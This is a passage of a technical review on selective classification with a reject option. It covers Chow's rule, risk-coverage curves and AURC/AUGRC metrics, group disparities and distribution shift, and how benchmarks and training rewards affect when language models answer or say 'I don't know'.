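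El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped the assumption that the data are noise-free. Their classifier aims to match the best classifier in the family wherever it issues a label, so it still makes that classifier's errors on those inputs. Under certain conditions on the data and the family, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks with the number of training examples m, at best like 1/√m. Four times as many examples would then halve the rejections. The method is hard to run because it requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is computationally infeasible for most families.

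### Single cases, subgroups and new data

A guarantee on selective risk doesn't apply to any single case or subgroup. If one bank branch sends only digits from group D, 30% of the labels the machine issues for that branch will be wrong, even though the machine meets its 10% target over all branches.

Engineers can choose a separate threshold for each branch so that each has its own guarantee. But *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies risk control to a detector for laser scans, notes that such guarantees become uninformative when a subset has few data points. Certifying a 10% error target at 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted cases, even if the classifier labels them all correctly.

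The guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the validation data. The simplest violation is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input's label probabilities stay the same. Suppose group A falls from 20% to 10% of digits and group D rises from 20% to 30%. The machine from the 10% example, which labels groups A to C and 45% of group D, now has a selective risk of 12.8%. Chow's rule with known posteriors and a fixed price is unaffected, because each digit's conditional error hasn't changed.

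Reweighting the validation data restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Each validation case gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before. In the example, group A cases get a weight of 0.5 and group D cases get 1.5. This works only if engineers can estimate the ratios, and it can't help with inputs that never occurred in the validation data.

When the data may change in any way, no method can guarantee low error while labelling everything. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee must either assume some structure or let the classifier abstain. PQ learning, an approach from 2020, relies on abstention. The learner gets labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled inputs from the new one, and may abstain on new inputs it can't reliably label. The more the new inputs differ from the old, the more of them it may have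 to reject.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Chow's rule rejects ambiguous inputs but can fail to reject unfamiliar ones, because the classifier may assign them a high probability. Many classifiers compute a score, the logit difference, that grows in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary between two classes. If typical training examples have a logit difference of 2, the classifier gives them a top-class probability of 0.88. An input ten times as far from the boundary has a logit difference of 20 and a probability of more than 0.99999999, even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

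One remedy is to test separately for unfamiliar inputs. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) scored each input for likely error and for unfamiliarity, and accepted it only if it passed a threshold on each score. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on a mixture of familiar images and outliers, counting every accepted outlier as an error. The near outliers were other everyday photographs, and the far outliers included handwritten digits and pictures of textures.

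They measured performance with the F1 score, out of 100, which combines the share of accepted inputs that the network labels correctly with the share of familiar inputs that it both accepts and labels correctly. With the top softmax probability alone, the network scored 67.4 on the mixture with near outliers and 57.0 on the one with far outliers. The best of the added unfamiliarity scores raised these to 67.7 and 59.2. Adding a second score can't lower the F1 score in this test, because the researchers chose the best pair of thresholds on the test data.

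The gain is therefore small, especially for near outliers, which seem more likely in many applications. Better training helped more. A method that combined stronger image augmentation with changes to the optimisation raised the scores to 70.7 and 61.4 using the softmax probability alone.

Li and colleagues also tested whether thresholds carry over from one kind of outlier to another. They chose both thresholds using photographs as outliers and then applied them to handwritten digits. The F1 score was 26.0, while the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. Rules that used only one score did slightly worse, at 24.4 and 24.9. The best softmax threshold fell from 0.93 with the photographs to 0.37 with the digits, so an engineer who doesn't know what outliers to expect has little basis for choosing one.

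The mass-spectrum study avoided a similar problem by always including the true molecule in its list of candidates. A chemist who analyses an unknown substance can't be sure the list includes it, and a candidate may rank first only because the true molecule is missing.

### A medical threshold applied to new data

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested how well fixed thresholds work when the data change. They trained five networks on TN5000, a set of 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, 71.5% of them malignant. The system sends an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if their average probability of cancer is neither high nor low. Otherwise it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed.

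The researchers set the thresholds so that at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be for malignant nodules. On TN5000 images held back for testing, the figure was 95.1%, and the system sent 31% of images to a radiologist. The researchers then trained a final version on TN5000, froze all its settings and applied it to 614 images from another dataset, TN3K. Of those 614 images, 38.4% showed malignant nodules.

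| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were malignant | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The system rejected twice as many images on the new data, but that wasn't enough to keep the error rate down. A stricter version, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test, sent 83.7% of images to a radiologist. Only 76.6% of its biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules, and none of the five versions did better than 77.3%.

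Part of the drop comes from the lower share of malignant nodules in TN3K. If the system had recommended biopsies for the same fractions of malignant and benign nodules as on TN5000, about 83% of its recommendations would have been for malignant ones. The rest comes from worse performance on both classes. The system recommended a biopsy for 22% of benign nodules, up from 10% on TN5000, and for 58% of malignant ones, down from 80%.

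Nodule positions were also marked differently in the two datasets, which affected how the researchers cropped the images, and they can't separate this effect from differences between patients or scanners. The thresholds had no formal guarantee, since the researchers tuned them to meet the target on a few hundred images. But a binomial bound computed on TN5000 would not have guaranteed anything on TN3K, because it also assumes that both sets come from the same source. Sadib and colleagues conclude that each site needs to recalibrate the system and check the thresholds on its own patients.

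## Measuring the trade-off with risk–coverage curves

Each threshold gives a classifier one coverage and one selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage, so researchers can compare classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold.

### Drawing the curve

An engineer sorts a set of labelled test cases by confidence score, highest first, and accepts them one at a time. After k of n cases, the coverage is k/n and the selective risk is the share of wrong predictions among those k. If the first four predictions are right, right, wrong and right, the selective risk is 0, 0, 33% and then 25%. The scores affect the selective risk only by determining the order of the cases.

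In the running example, the classifier accepts group A first and group E last. The table also gives the generalized risk, which divides the errors by all n cases instead of the k accepted ones.

| Coverage | Groups labelled | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Generalized risk if selection is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 1% | 0.2% | 3.84% |
| 40% | A, B | 3% | 1.2% | 7.68% |
| 60% | A, B, C | 7% | 4.2% | 11.52% |
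| 80% | A, B, C, D | 12.75% | 10.2% | 15.36% |
| 100% | All | 19.2% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

A classifier that chooses at random which cases to decide has a selective risk of 19.2% at every coverage, so its curve is flat. Jürgens and colleagues use this flat line as their baseline. Every curve for the same labels ends at the same point on the right, because at full coverage the order in which cases are accepted no longer matters.

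### Reading the price off the slope

Generalized risk makes it easier to find the best coverage for a given reject cost d. Accepting group D raises coverage by 20 percentage points and generalized risk by 6 points, so the slope of the curve there is 6/20 = 0.30, which is group D's conditional error. In general, the slope at any coverage is the conditional error of the next case the classifier would accept.

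At coverage c, the total cost is

generalized risk + d × (1 − c).

Accepting a few more cases adds the slope times their share to the first term and subtracts d times their share from the second. The classifier should accept cases until the slope passes d. With d at 0.2, the best coverage is 60%, because the slope is 0.15 just below that point and 0.30 just above it. This is equivalent to Chow's rule, since the slope passes d exactly where the conditional error does. A line with slope d through the curve at 60% coverage reaches a height equal to the total cost, here 0.122, at 100% coverage.

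An engineer can't use the selective-risk curve in this way, because its height is the average error rate over all accepted cases. At 80% coverage that average is only 12.75%, although group D's error rate of 30% is well above d.

With real data, each accepted case adds either 0 or 1/n to the generalized risk, so the curve moves in steps and the engineer has to estimate its slope from many neighbouring cases. Estimating a slope of 0.2 to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 250 labelled cases near the threshold.

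### Summarising the curve as an area

Many papers reduce the curve to one number. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. If Eₖ is the number of errors among the k most confident cases, then

AURC = (1/n) Σₖ Eₖ/k.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets it as the selective risk to expect if somebody chose the target coverage uniformly at random. The same average for generalized risk is

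AUGRC = (1/n) Σₖ Eₖ/n.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed AUGRC as a replacement for AURC. Lower values are better for both.

The five rows of the table average 0.0859 for selective risk and 0.070 for generalized risk. These averages overstate the areas under the curves because each row gives the risk at the end of a group, where it is highest. Accepting cases one at a time from a large sample gives an AURC of 0.0697 and an AUGRC of 0.0508.

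Excess AURC is a classifier's AURC minus that of the oracle introduced earlier, which accepts all correctly labelled inputs before any mislabelled ones. At the example's accuracy of 80.8%, the oracle's AURC is 0.0197, so the excess is 0.050, even though the example uses the true posteriors.

AUGRC depends on only two quantities. One is the accuracy a. The other is the ranking quality q, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Traub and colleagues showed that

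AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

In the example, q is 0.791 and the two terms are 0.0324 and 0.0184, the second of which is the oracle's AUGRC. Traub and colleagues describe the sum as the probability that, in two random cases, either both labels are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. But that probability is twice the AUGRC. The AUGRC is the probability that the first label is wrong and has a higher confidence than the second.

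### The objections to AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk makes sense at a fixed threshold, where a patient wants to know how far to trust a label the system has issued, but that it should not be averaged over thresholds. They mainly object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues derived this weight exactly in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024). If the classifier accepts a case when coverage reaches c, an error on that case has a weight of −ln c in the AURC and 1 − c in the AUGRC. An error at 50% coverage has weights of 0.69 and 0.50, while one at 1% coverage has weights of 4.6 and 0.99. Moving an error from the middle of the ranking to near the top thus multiplies its contribution by almost seven in the AURC and almost two in the AUGRC.

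As a result, a classifier with more errors and a worse ranking can have a better AURC. The table compares three classifiers on ten cases each.

| Ranks of the wrong labels | Accuracy | Ranking quality q | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The last classifier has a lower AURC than the first, even though it is less accurate and ranks its cases worse, because the first misclassified its most confident case.

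Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They compared two networks, one trained with an option to abstain and one that estimates uncertainty from repeated runs with random parts switched off. The abstaining network had higher accuracy and better ranking, but a worse AURC. Only four of its 446 errors fell among the 27% of images it was most confident about, but they raised the AURC significantly. Both networks' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set's labels.

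They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable when they resampled the test data, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The extra weight may or may not be a flaw, depending on how people will use the classifier. At 10% coverage, the first classifier in the table above is wrong every time it issues a label, which is a serious defect if d is very small and the classifier will label only its most confident cases. But AUGRC fits Chow's costs better because, unlike AURC, it is directly linked to the total cost. The average total cost over all coverages is AUGRC + d/2, so the classifier with the lower AUGRC also has the lower average cost, whatever d is.

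Several later papers have kept AURC without answering these objections directly. Zhou and colleagues mention them, then treat AURC as a weighted average loss. The weights −ln c average to 1, so AURC redistributes the classifier's risk among the cases. This explains what AURC measures but doesn't justify those weights. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares AURC's weights with those in an existing training loss, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same formula for language models.

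### Small samples

An AURC computed from a test set estimates its value over all possible cases. Zhou and colleagues showed that the estimated weights are generally biased, too low for the most confident cases and too high for the least confident ones. One reason is that −ln c has no upper limit, while the largest weight in a sample of n cases is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 cases.

The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and they proved that the estimation error falls at least as fast as √(ln n / n), up to a constant. The abstract gives a faster rate, √(ln n) / n, which the proof doesn't support. Under the proven bound, a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about eight, compared with ten for an ordinary average.

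They also tested SELE, a lower bound on AURC that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* had proposed for use in training. On a set of product reviews, SELE was well below the true AURC, and doubling it, as its inventors suggested, gave too high a value. It still worked well as a training loss. On CIFAR-10, a small network fine-tuned with either SELE or the direct estimate had an AURC of 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 with the usual cross-entropy loss.

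Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, called folds. For each fold, they train a network on the other four and test it on that one. They can then average the five AURCs or pool all the test cases into a single curve, and the two results can differ considerably.

Albzour and Lam (2026) reported both in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They classified 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal, and compared a single network with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from two networks.

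| | Single network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|
| AURC, average of five folds | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| AURC, pooled | 0.0072 | 0.0020 |
| Coverage before the first error, pooled | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Errors at full coverage | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |

The ensemble cuts the AURC by about half when the AURC is averaged over folds, but by 72% when the predictions from all folds are pooled. Albzour and Lam explain that pooling mixes confidence scores from networks with different temperatures. Suppose one network assigns a confidence of 0.7 to its correct labels and 0.6 to its wrong ones, and another assigns 0.9 and 0.8. Each ranks its own cases perfectly, but the pooled ranking puts the second network's errors above the first network's correct labels. A hospital would normally use one trained system with one set of scores, so the average over folds is the better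 guide.

The large gap between 18.3% and 72.8% coverage depends on the rank of a single error for each classifier. If the single network had been right on the image behind its error, its coverage figure would have risen to where its next error occurred. The ensemble's run of about 667 labels without an error is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.45%, at 95% confidence, even if the researchers had chosen the cut-off in advance. The stronger evidence for the ensemble is its lower AURC in all five folds.

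### Comparing two classifiers by their areas

Two curves can cross, in which case the better classifier depends on the coverage. Suppose a second classifier also sorts its inputs into five equal groups, but with conditional errors of 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. Its overall error rate is 15%, lower than the 19.2% of the classifier in the running example, but it is less reliable on its most confident cases.

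| | Running example | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AURC from five points | 0.0859 | 0.0833 |
| AURC from the full curve | 0.0697 | 0.0742 |
| AUGRC from the full curve | 0.0508 | 0.0450 |
| Total cost at d = 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| Total cost at d = 0.30 | 0.162 | 0.140 |

At d = 0.05, the rival is no better than rejecting every case, and the original classifier does better. At d = 0.30, the rival does better. No single area can rank the two classifiers correctly at both values of d. The two AURC figures also rank them differently, because the five-point average skips the lowest coverages, where the rival is weakest. Readers therefore can't directly compare values from papers that compute the area differently. Albzour and Lam, for example, start their integration at a coverage of 1/n instead of 0, and warn that this makes their values slightly larger.

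The area under the curve also averages over coverages that nobody will use. A clinic with enough staff to review 30% of its scans doesn't need the curve below 70% coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the AUGRC over only the relevant range. A designer with a rough idea of d can do better by comparing the total loss from errors and rejections across plausible values of d.

Another difficulty is that AURC combines label accuracy with ranking quality, as *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes in a test of classifiers paired with a "sidekick" model. This makes AURC useful for choosing which system to deploy, since both affect the expected loss. But a lower AURC doesn't show that one confidence score is better than another, because a more accurate classifier can have a lower AURC even if its confidence score ranks predictions less well.

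Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's error rate, although it was meant to isolate the ranking. If two classifiers with error rates of 5% and 20% both rank their cases at random, their scores are equally useless, yet their excess AURCs are about 0.049 and 0.179. Jürgens and colleagues rescale the AURC so that the oracle gets 0 and random selection gets 1, which gives both of these classifiers a 1. An engineer interested only in the ranking can also report q.

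### When some errors are worse than others

Standard risk–coverage curves weight every error equally. In the study of cervical cells, the ensemble made fewer errors than the single network but missed more abnormal cells. At full coverage, the ensemble missed 14 and raised 11 false alarms, while the single network missed 10 and raised 21. The single network is therefore better at that coverage if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which is likely in cancer screening. The AURC does not reflect this difference in severity. Albzour and Lam acknowledge the problem and recommend a curve that weights errors by their clinical consequences as the next step.

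*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that AURC can't distinguish two systems whose errors fall at the same ranks, however different the costs of those errors. AURC can also put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose two cheque readers rank the same ten digits identically and each makes one mistake. The first misreads the digit at rank 8, at a cost of 9, and the second misreads the digit at rank 2, at a cost of 1. Their AURCs are 0.034 and 0.193, so the first reader looks much better. *UtilityBench* instead uses average utility over all coverages, with a correct answer worth 1, and by that measure the second reader is better.

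The optimal threshold is the general form of Chow's rule given earlier, with a separate error cost for each case. When errors differ in cost, ranking cases by the probability that their labels are correct is no longer best, and the resulting loss is unbounded unless the costs are bounded. The simplest fix is to add up the costs of the accepted errors instead of counting the errors. The slope of the generalized-risk curve is then the expected cost of labelling the next case, and the classifier should stop accepting cases when that slope exceeds the cost of rejecting.

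One can also draw a separate curve for the errors that matter most. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, using 39,970 photographs of the retina. Their main measure of risk covered patients who needed treatment and whose photographs the classifier didn't hand over, and it was the share of these patients whom the classifier labelled as safe. They scored each photograph by how much the model's uncertainty concerned the serious grades of the disease. This reduced the risk by 34.7% compared with a standard score for the model's total uncertainty. The measure leaves out false alarms, so a second curve is needed to show any increase in them.

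### Gaps between groups

Average risk can fall while risk rises for some of the people affected. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets where classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

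The researchers defined groups by the true label together with the shortcut feature, such as patients with fluid but no tube or other support device. They then raised the confidence threshold and measured the accuracy of the issued labels in each group. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, its accuracy fell as the classifier rejected more cases.
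- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, its accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as average coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the classifier's confidence if its label is right and the negative of that confidence if its label is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ rejects every case with a margin between −τ and τ. A group's accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how many have margins above τ and how many have margins below −τ.

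Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. At full coverage, 84% of the group's labels are right. With the threshold τ set to 1, half the group has a margin above 1 and 2.3% has one below −1, so accuracy among the issued labels rises to 96%. In a second group with mean −0.3 and the same standard deviation, accuracy at full coverage is 38%. The same threshold leaves 9.7% of the group with correct labels and 24.2% with wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 29%. Jones and colleagues proved that for normal curves and many other symmetric shapes, rejection raises accuracy when full-coverage accuracy is above 50% and lowers it when full-coverage accuracy is below 50%.

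Rejection can widen the gaps between groups even when it helps every group. The researchers compared each classifier with a reference that issued the same numbers of right and wrong labels, but drew them at random from all the classifier's right and wrong labels, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially worse with the real classifiers than with this reference.

Some of this effect can occur even with perfect probabilities, because the groups depend on the true label. Suppose 900 patients each have a 1% chance of disease and 100 have a 60% chance, which makes 69 sick patients on average. A classifier that never rejects a patient identifies 60 of them and misses 9. With d at 0.2, Chow's rule rejects the 100 high-risk patients and labels the other 900 healthy. Accuracy among the sick patients who get a label drops from 87% to zero, but the rule still misses only 9, and the other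 60 go to a doctor.

Rejecting more cases can never increase the number of wrong labels in any group. Each group's generalized risk reflects that number, while its selective risk shows how far people in the group can trust a label they receive. Group coverage also matters, because a group with many rejections must wait for more reviews. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

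Group distributionally robust optimization is a partial remedy. It trains a network to reduce its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups at full coverage, and rejection then improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. Small gaps relative to the random reference remained on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method requires group labels for the training data, which are not always available.

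The experiments on balanced error described earlier showed a related gap between common and rare classes. Both results are reasons to plot a curve for each group as well as the average, if each group has enough test cases for a reliable curve.

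## Language models that may answer “I don't know”

When a language model is unsure of an answer, it often generates a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. It could instead reject the question by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The scoring they propose leads to the same threshold as Chow's rule.

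### Confidence targets

The proposal adds an instruction to each test question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The number t is the confidence target. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

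This is positive only when p is above t, so answering pays only above the target.

Relative to a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. Chow's reject cost, d, is the first loss divided by the second, or 1 − t, so his threshold, 1 − d, is t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and d is 0.25. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. For the cheque reader with d = 0.01, the target would be 0.99 and the penalty 99 points.

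*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, mostly uses a scheme in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the original points, so the best decisions are the same.

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Earlier tests of language models did too, but their prompts usually didn't mention the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state it, because a model can't set the right threshold without that information. We can show the difference by treating the five groups in the running example as groups of questions. Scores are per 100 questions.

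| Target t | Penalty | Groups worth answering | Score when following the target | Score when always answering | Score when always answering only A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | All | 80.8 | 80.8 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | All | 61.6 | 61.6 | 51.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | A, B, C | 43.2 | 23.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | A, B | 28.0 | −92.0 | 18.0 |

A model that adjusts to the stated target has the best score in every row, while each fixed policy has the best score in only some rows.

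### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An error and an abstention both score 1 point less than a correct answer, so d is 1 and the threshold is zero. A model asked for a stranger's birthday therefore maximizes its expected score by naming a date, even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine use this kind of right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

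The results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research. The other rows score the same answers with different penalties.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
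| Score at t = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors as the other model. The order reverses at any target above about 4%. At t = 0.5, both models score below 0, which is what abstaining on every question would have scored.

These models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so testing one model with and without extra caution is more informative. Kalai and colleagues ran such a test on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models made fewer errors with this method but also gave fewer correct answers.

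Suppose a model gives the right answer to some question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Two attempts are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. The check therefore cuts errors from 30% to 9% and accuracy from 70% to 49%. At t = 0.75 the expected score rises from −0.20 to 0.22, but an accuracy-only leaderboard would show only the drop in accuracy.

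The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from developers trying to raise such scores. That part of the argument plausibly assumes that developers choose data, training methods and models by their benchmark results.

The penalty is also open to dispute, because grading answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" treats all errors as equally bad. Inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues concede this, but reply that a stated target allows objective grading even if it is arbitrary. A developer who knows the consequences of each outcome in a particular application should still base t on them.

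### A benchmark with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions with the help of an automated system, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching. The headline score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions).

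Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. An error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so the threshold and d are both 0.5.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, answering 36% of questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly but about 49% incorrectly, and scored roughly −10. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the threshold for answering to one third.

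In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaders are Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score implies that it is wrong on about 22% of questions. Carbon's published figures imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Carbon is ahead at a threshold of 0.5, but Fable 5.1 would lead at any threshold below about 0.35.

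The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. On its own, this measure rewards declining to answer, since a model that never answers has a rate of zero. Argon isn't among the top three on the headline score, so it answers at most about half the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% in the company's overall ranking of models, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, the confidence a model needs before answering raises its expected score depends on its other results. If a model has 40 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, answering one more question raises its expected score only above about 59% confidence. With 20 right, 20 wrong and 60 abstentions,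 the threshold is about 43%.

If a model with Fable 5.1's results replaced an abstention with a correct answer, the total would barely change. Its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, because the same number of errors would be divided by fewer questions. The headline score is a better guide for a model that has to decide when to answer.

### Whether models adjust to the stakes

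The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. At launch, all but one of the models still attempted at least 65% of the questions, and none got more than 39% right. This suggests that a general request for caution has a limited effect. It doesn't show how well the models can follow a precise target, because the prompt didn't specify the threshold of 0.5.

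Kalai and colleagues found that language models respond somewhat when the prompt states how answers will be scored. With such a prompt, GPT-5-mini, which abstains often by default, became more accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. It had apparently been withholding guesses that it could make when wrong answers carried no penalty. Becoming more cautious as the penalty rises is harder, since the model has to identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

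A model can therefore answer fewer questions as t rises without dropping the right ones. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, and propose checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates across values of t. In the running example, raising t from 0.5 to 0.75 should cut the model's answer rate from 100% to 60% by making it drop groups D and E, on which it is right 62.5% of the time. A model that dropped the same number of questions at random would have the same answer rate, but would lose questions on which it is right 80.8% of the time.

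### What replaces the posterior probability

A digit classifier can assign a probability to each of its ten labels, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the answer's probability is spread over all those wordings. Developers use several substitutes for this probability, which estimate the probabilities of different events.

**Token probabilities.** A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model generates exactly that text. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France generates "Paris" with probability 0.50, "It's Paris" with 0.30, "The capital is Paris" with 0.15 and "Lyon" with 0.05. The answers naming Paris have a total probability of 0.95, but no single wording reaches a target of 0.75.

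The total probability of an answer tends to fall as the answer gets longer. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of only 0.36. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability of any event. It can still serve as a confidence score if an engineer sets the cut-off using labelled data.

**Agreement between samples.** The developer can ask the same question many times, group answers with the same meaning, and use the share in the largest group as a confidence score. This share estimates the chance that the model would give the same answer again. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a related score, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Such methods need a model, possibly the same one, to judge which answers mean the same thing, and they take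 several times as much computation as answering once.

Agreement between repeated answers is a useful check when a model invents a new answer each time, but not when it repeats a mistake. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 every time, so at least one of those wrong numbers made up half or more of the answers.

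**Stated confidence.** The model can also write a probability, such as 80%, next to its answer. Chow's rule depends on the probability that the answer is correct, however it is worded, and only this number refers to that probability directly. But the number is generated text like the rest of the reply, and its calibration depends on training.

All three are harder to use for long replies. If a biography contains ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. With a target of 75%, a model that treats any false claim as an error should withhold the whole biography, even though each claim meets the target. Kalai and colleagues suggest that counting degrees of hallucination would be natural in such cases. A model could then apply the target to each claim and leave out those that fall short.

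### Training models to know when to abstain

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For problems with checkable answers, a common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward has the same threshold of zero as an ordinary benchmark, and it gives the model no incentive to report its confidence honestly.

One alternative is to use the confidence-target scores as rewards, so that the model learns to abstain when its confidence is below t. But if t is 0.75 and a weak model is less than 75% confident on nearly every question, it does best by always abstaining. It may learn to do so, and training then has no correct answers to reinforce.

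A second approach always rewards an answer but adds a penalty for misjudged confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* compares its own method with one of this kind, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states a confidence s, the reward is

1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.

If an answer is right with probability p, the model gets the highest expected reward, p², by stating a confidence s equal to p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. The model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. A developer can then compare the stated confidence with any target t, as in the plug-in rule, without retraining the model for each value.

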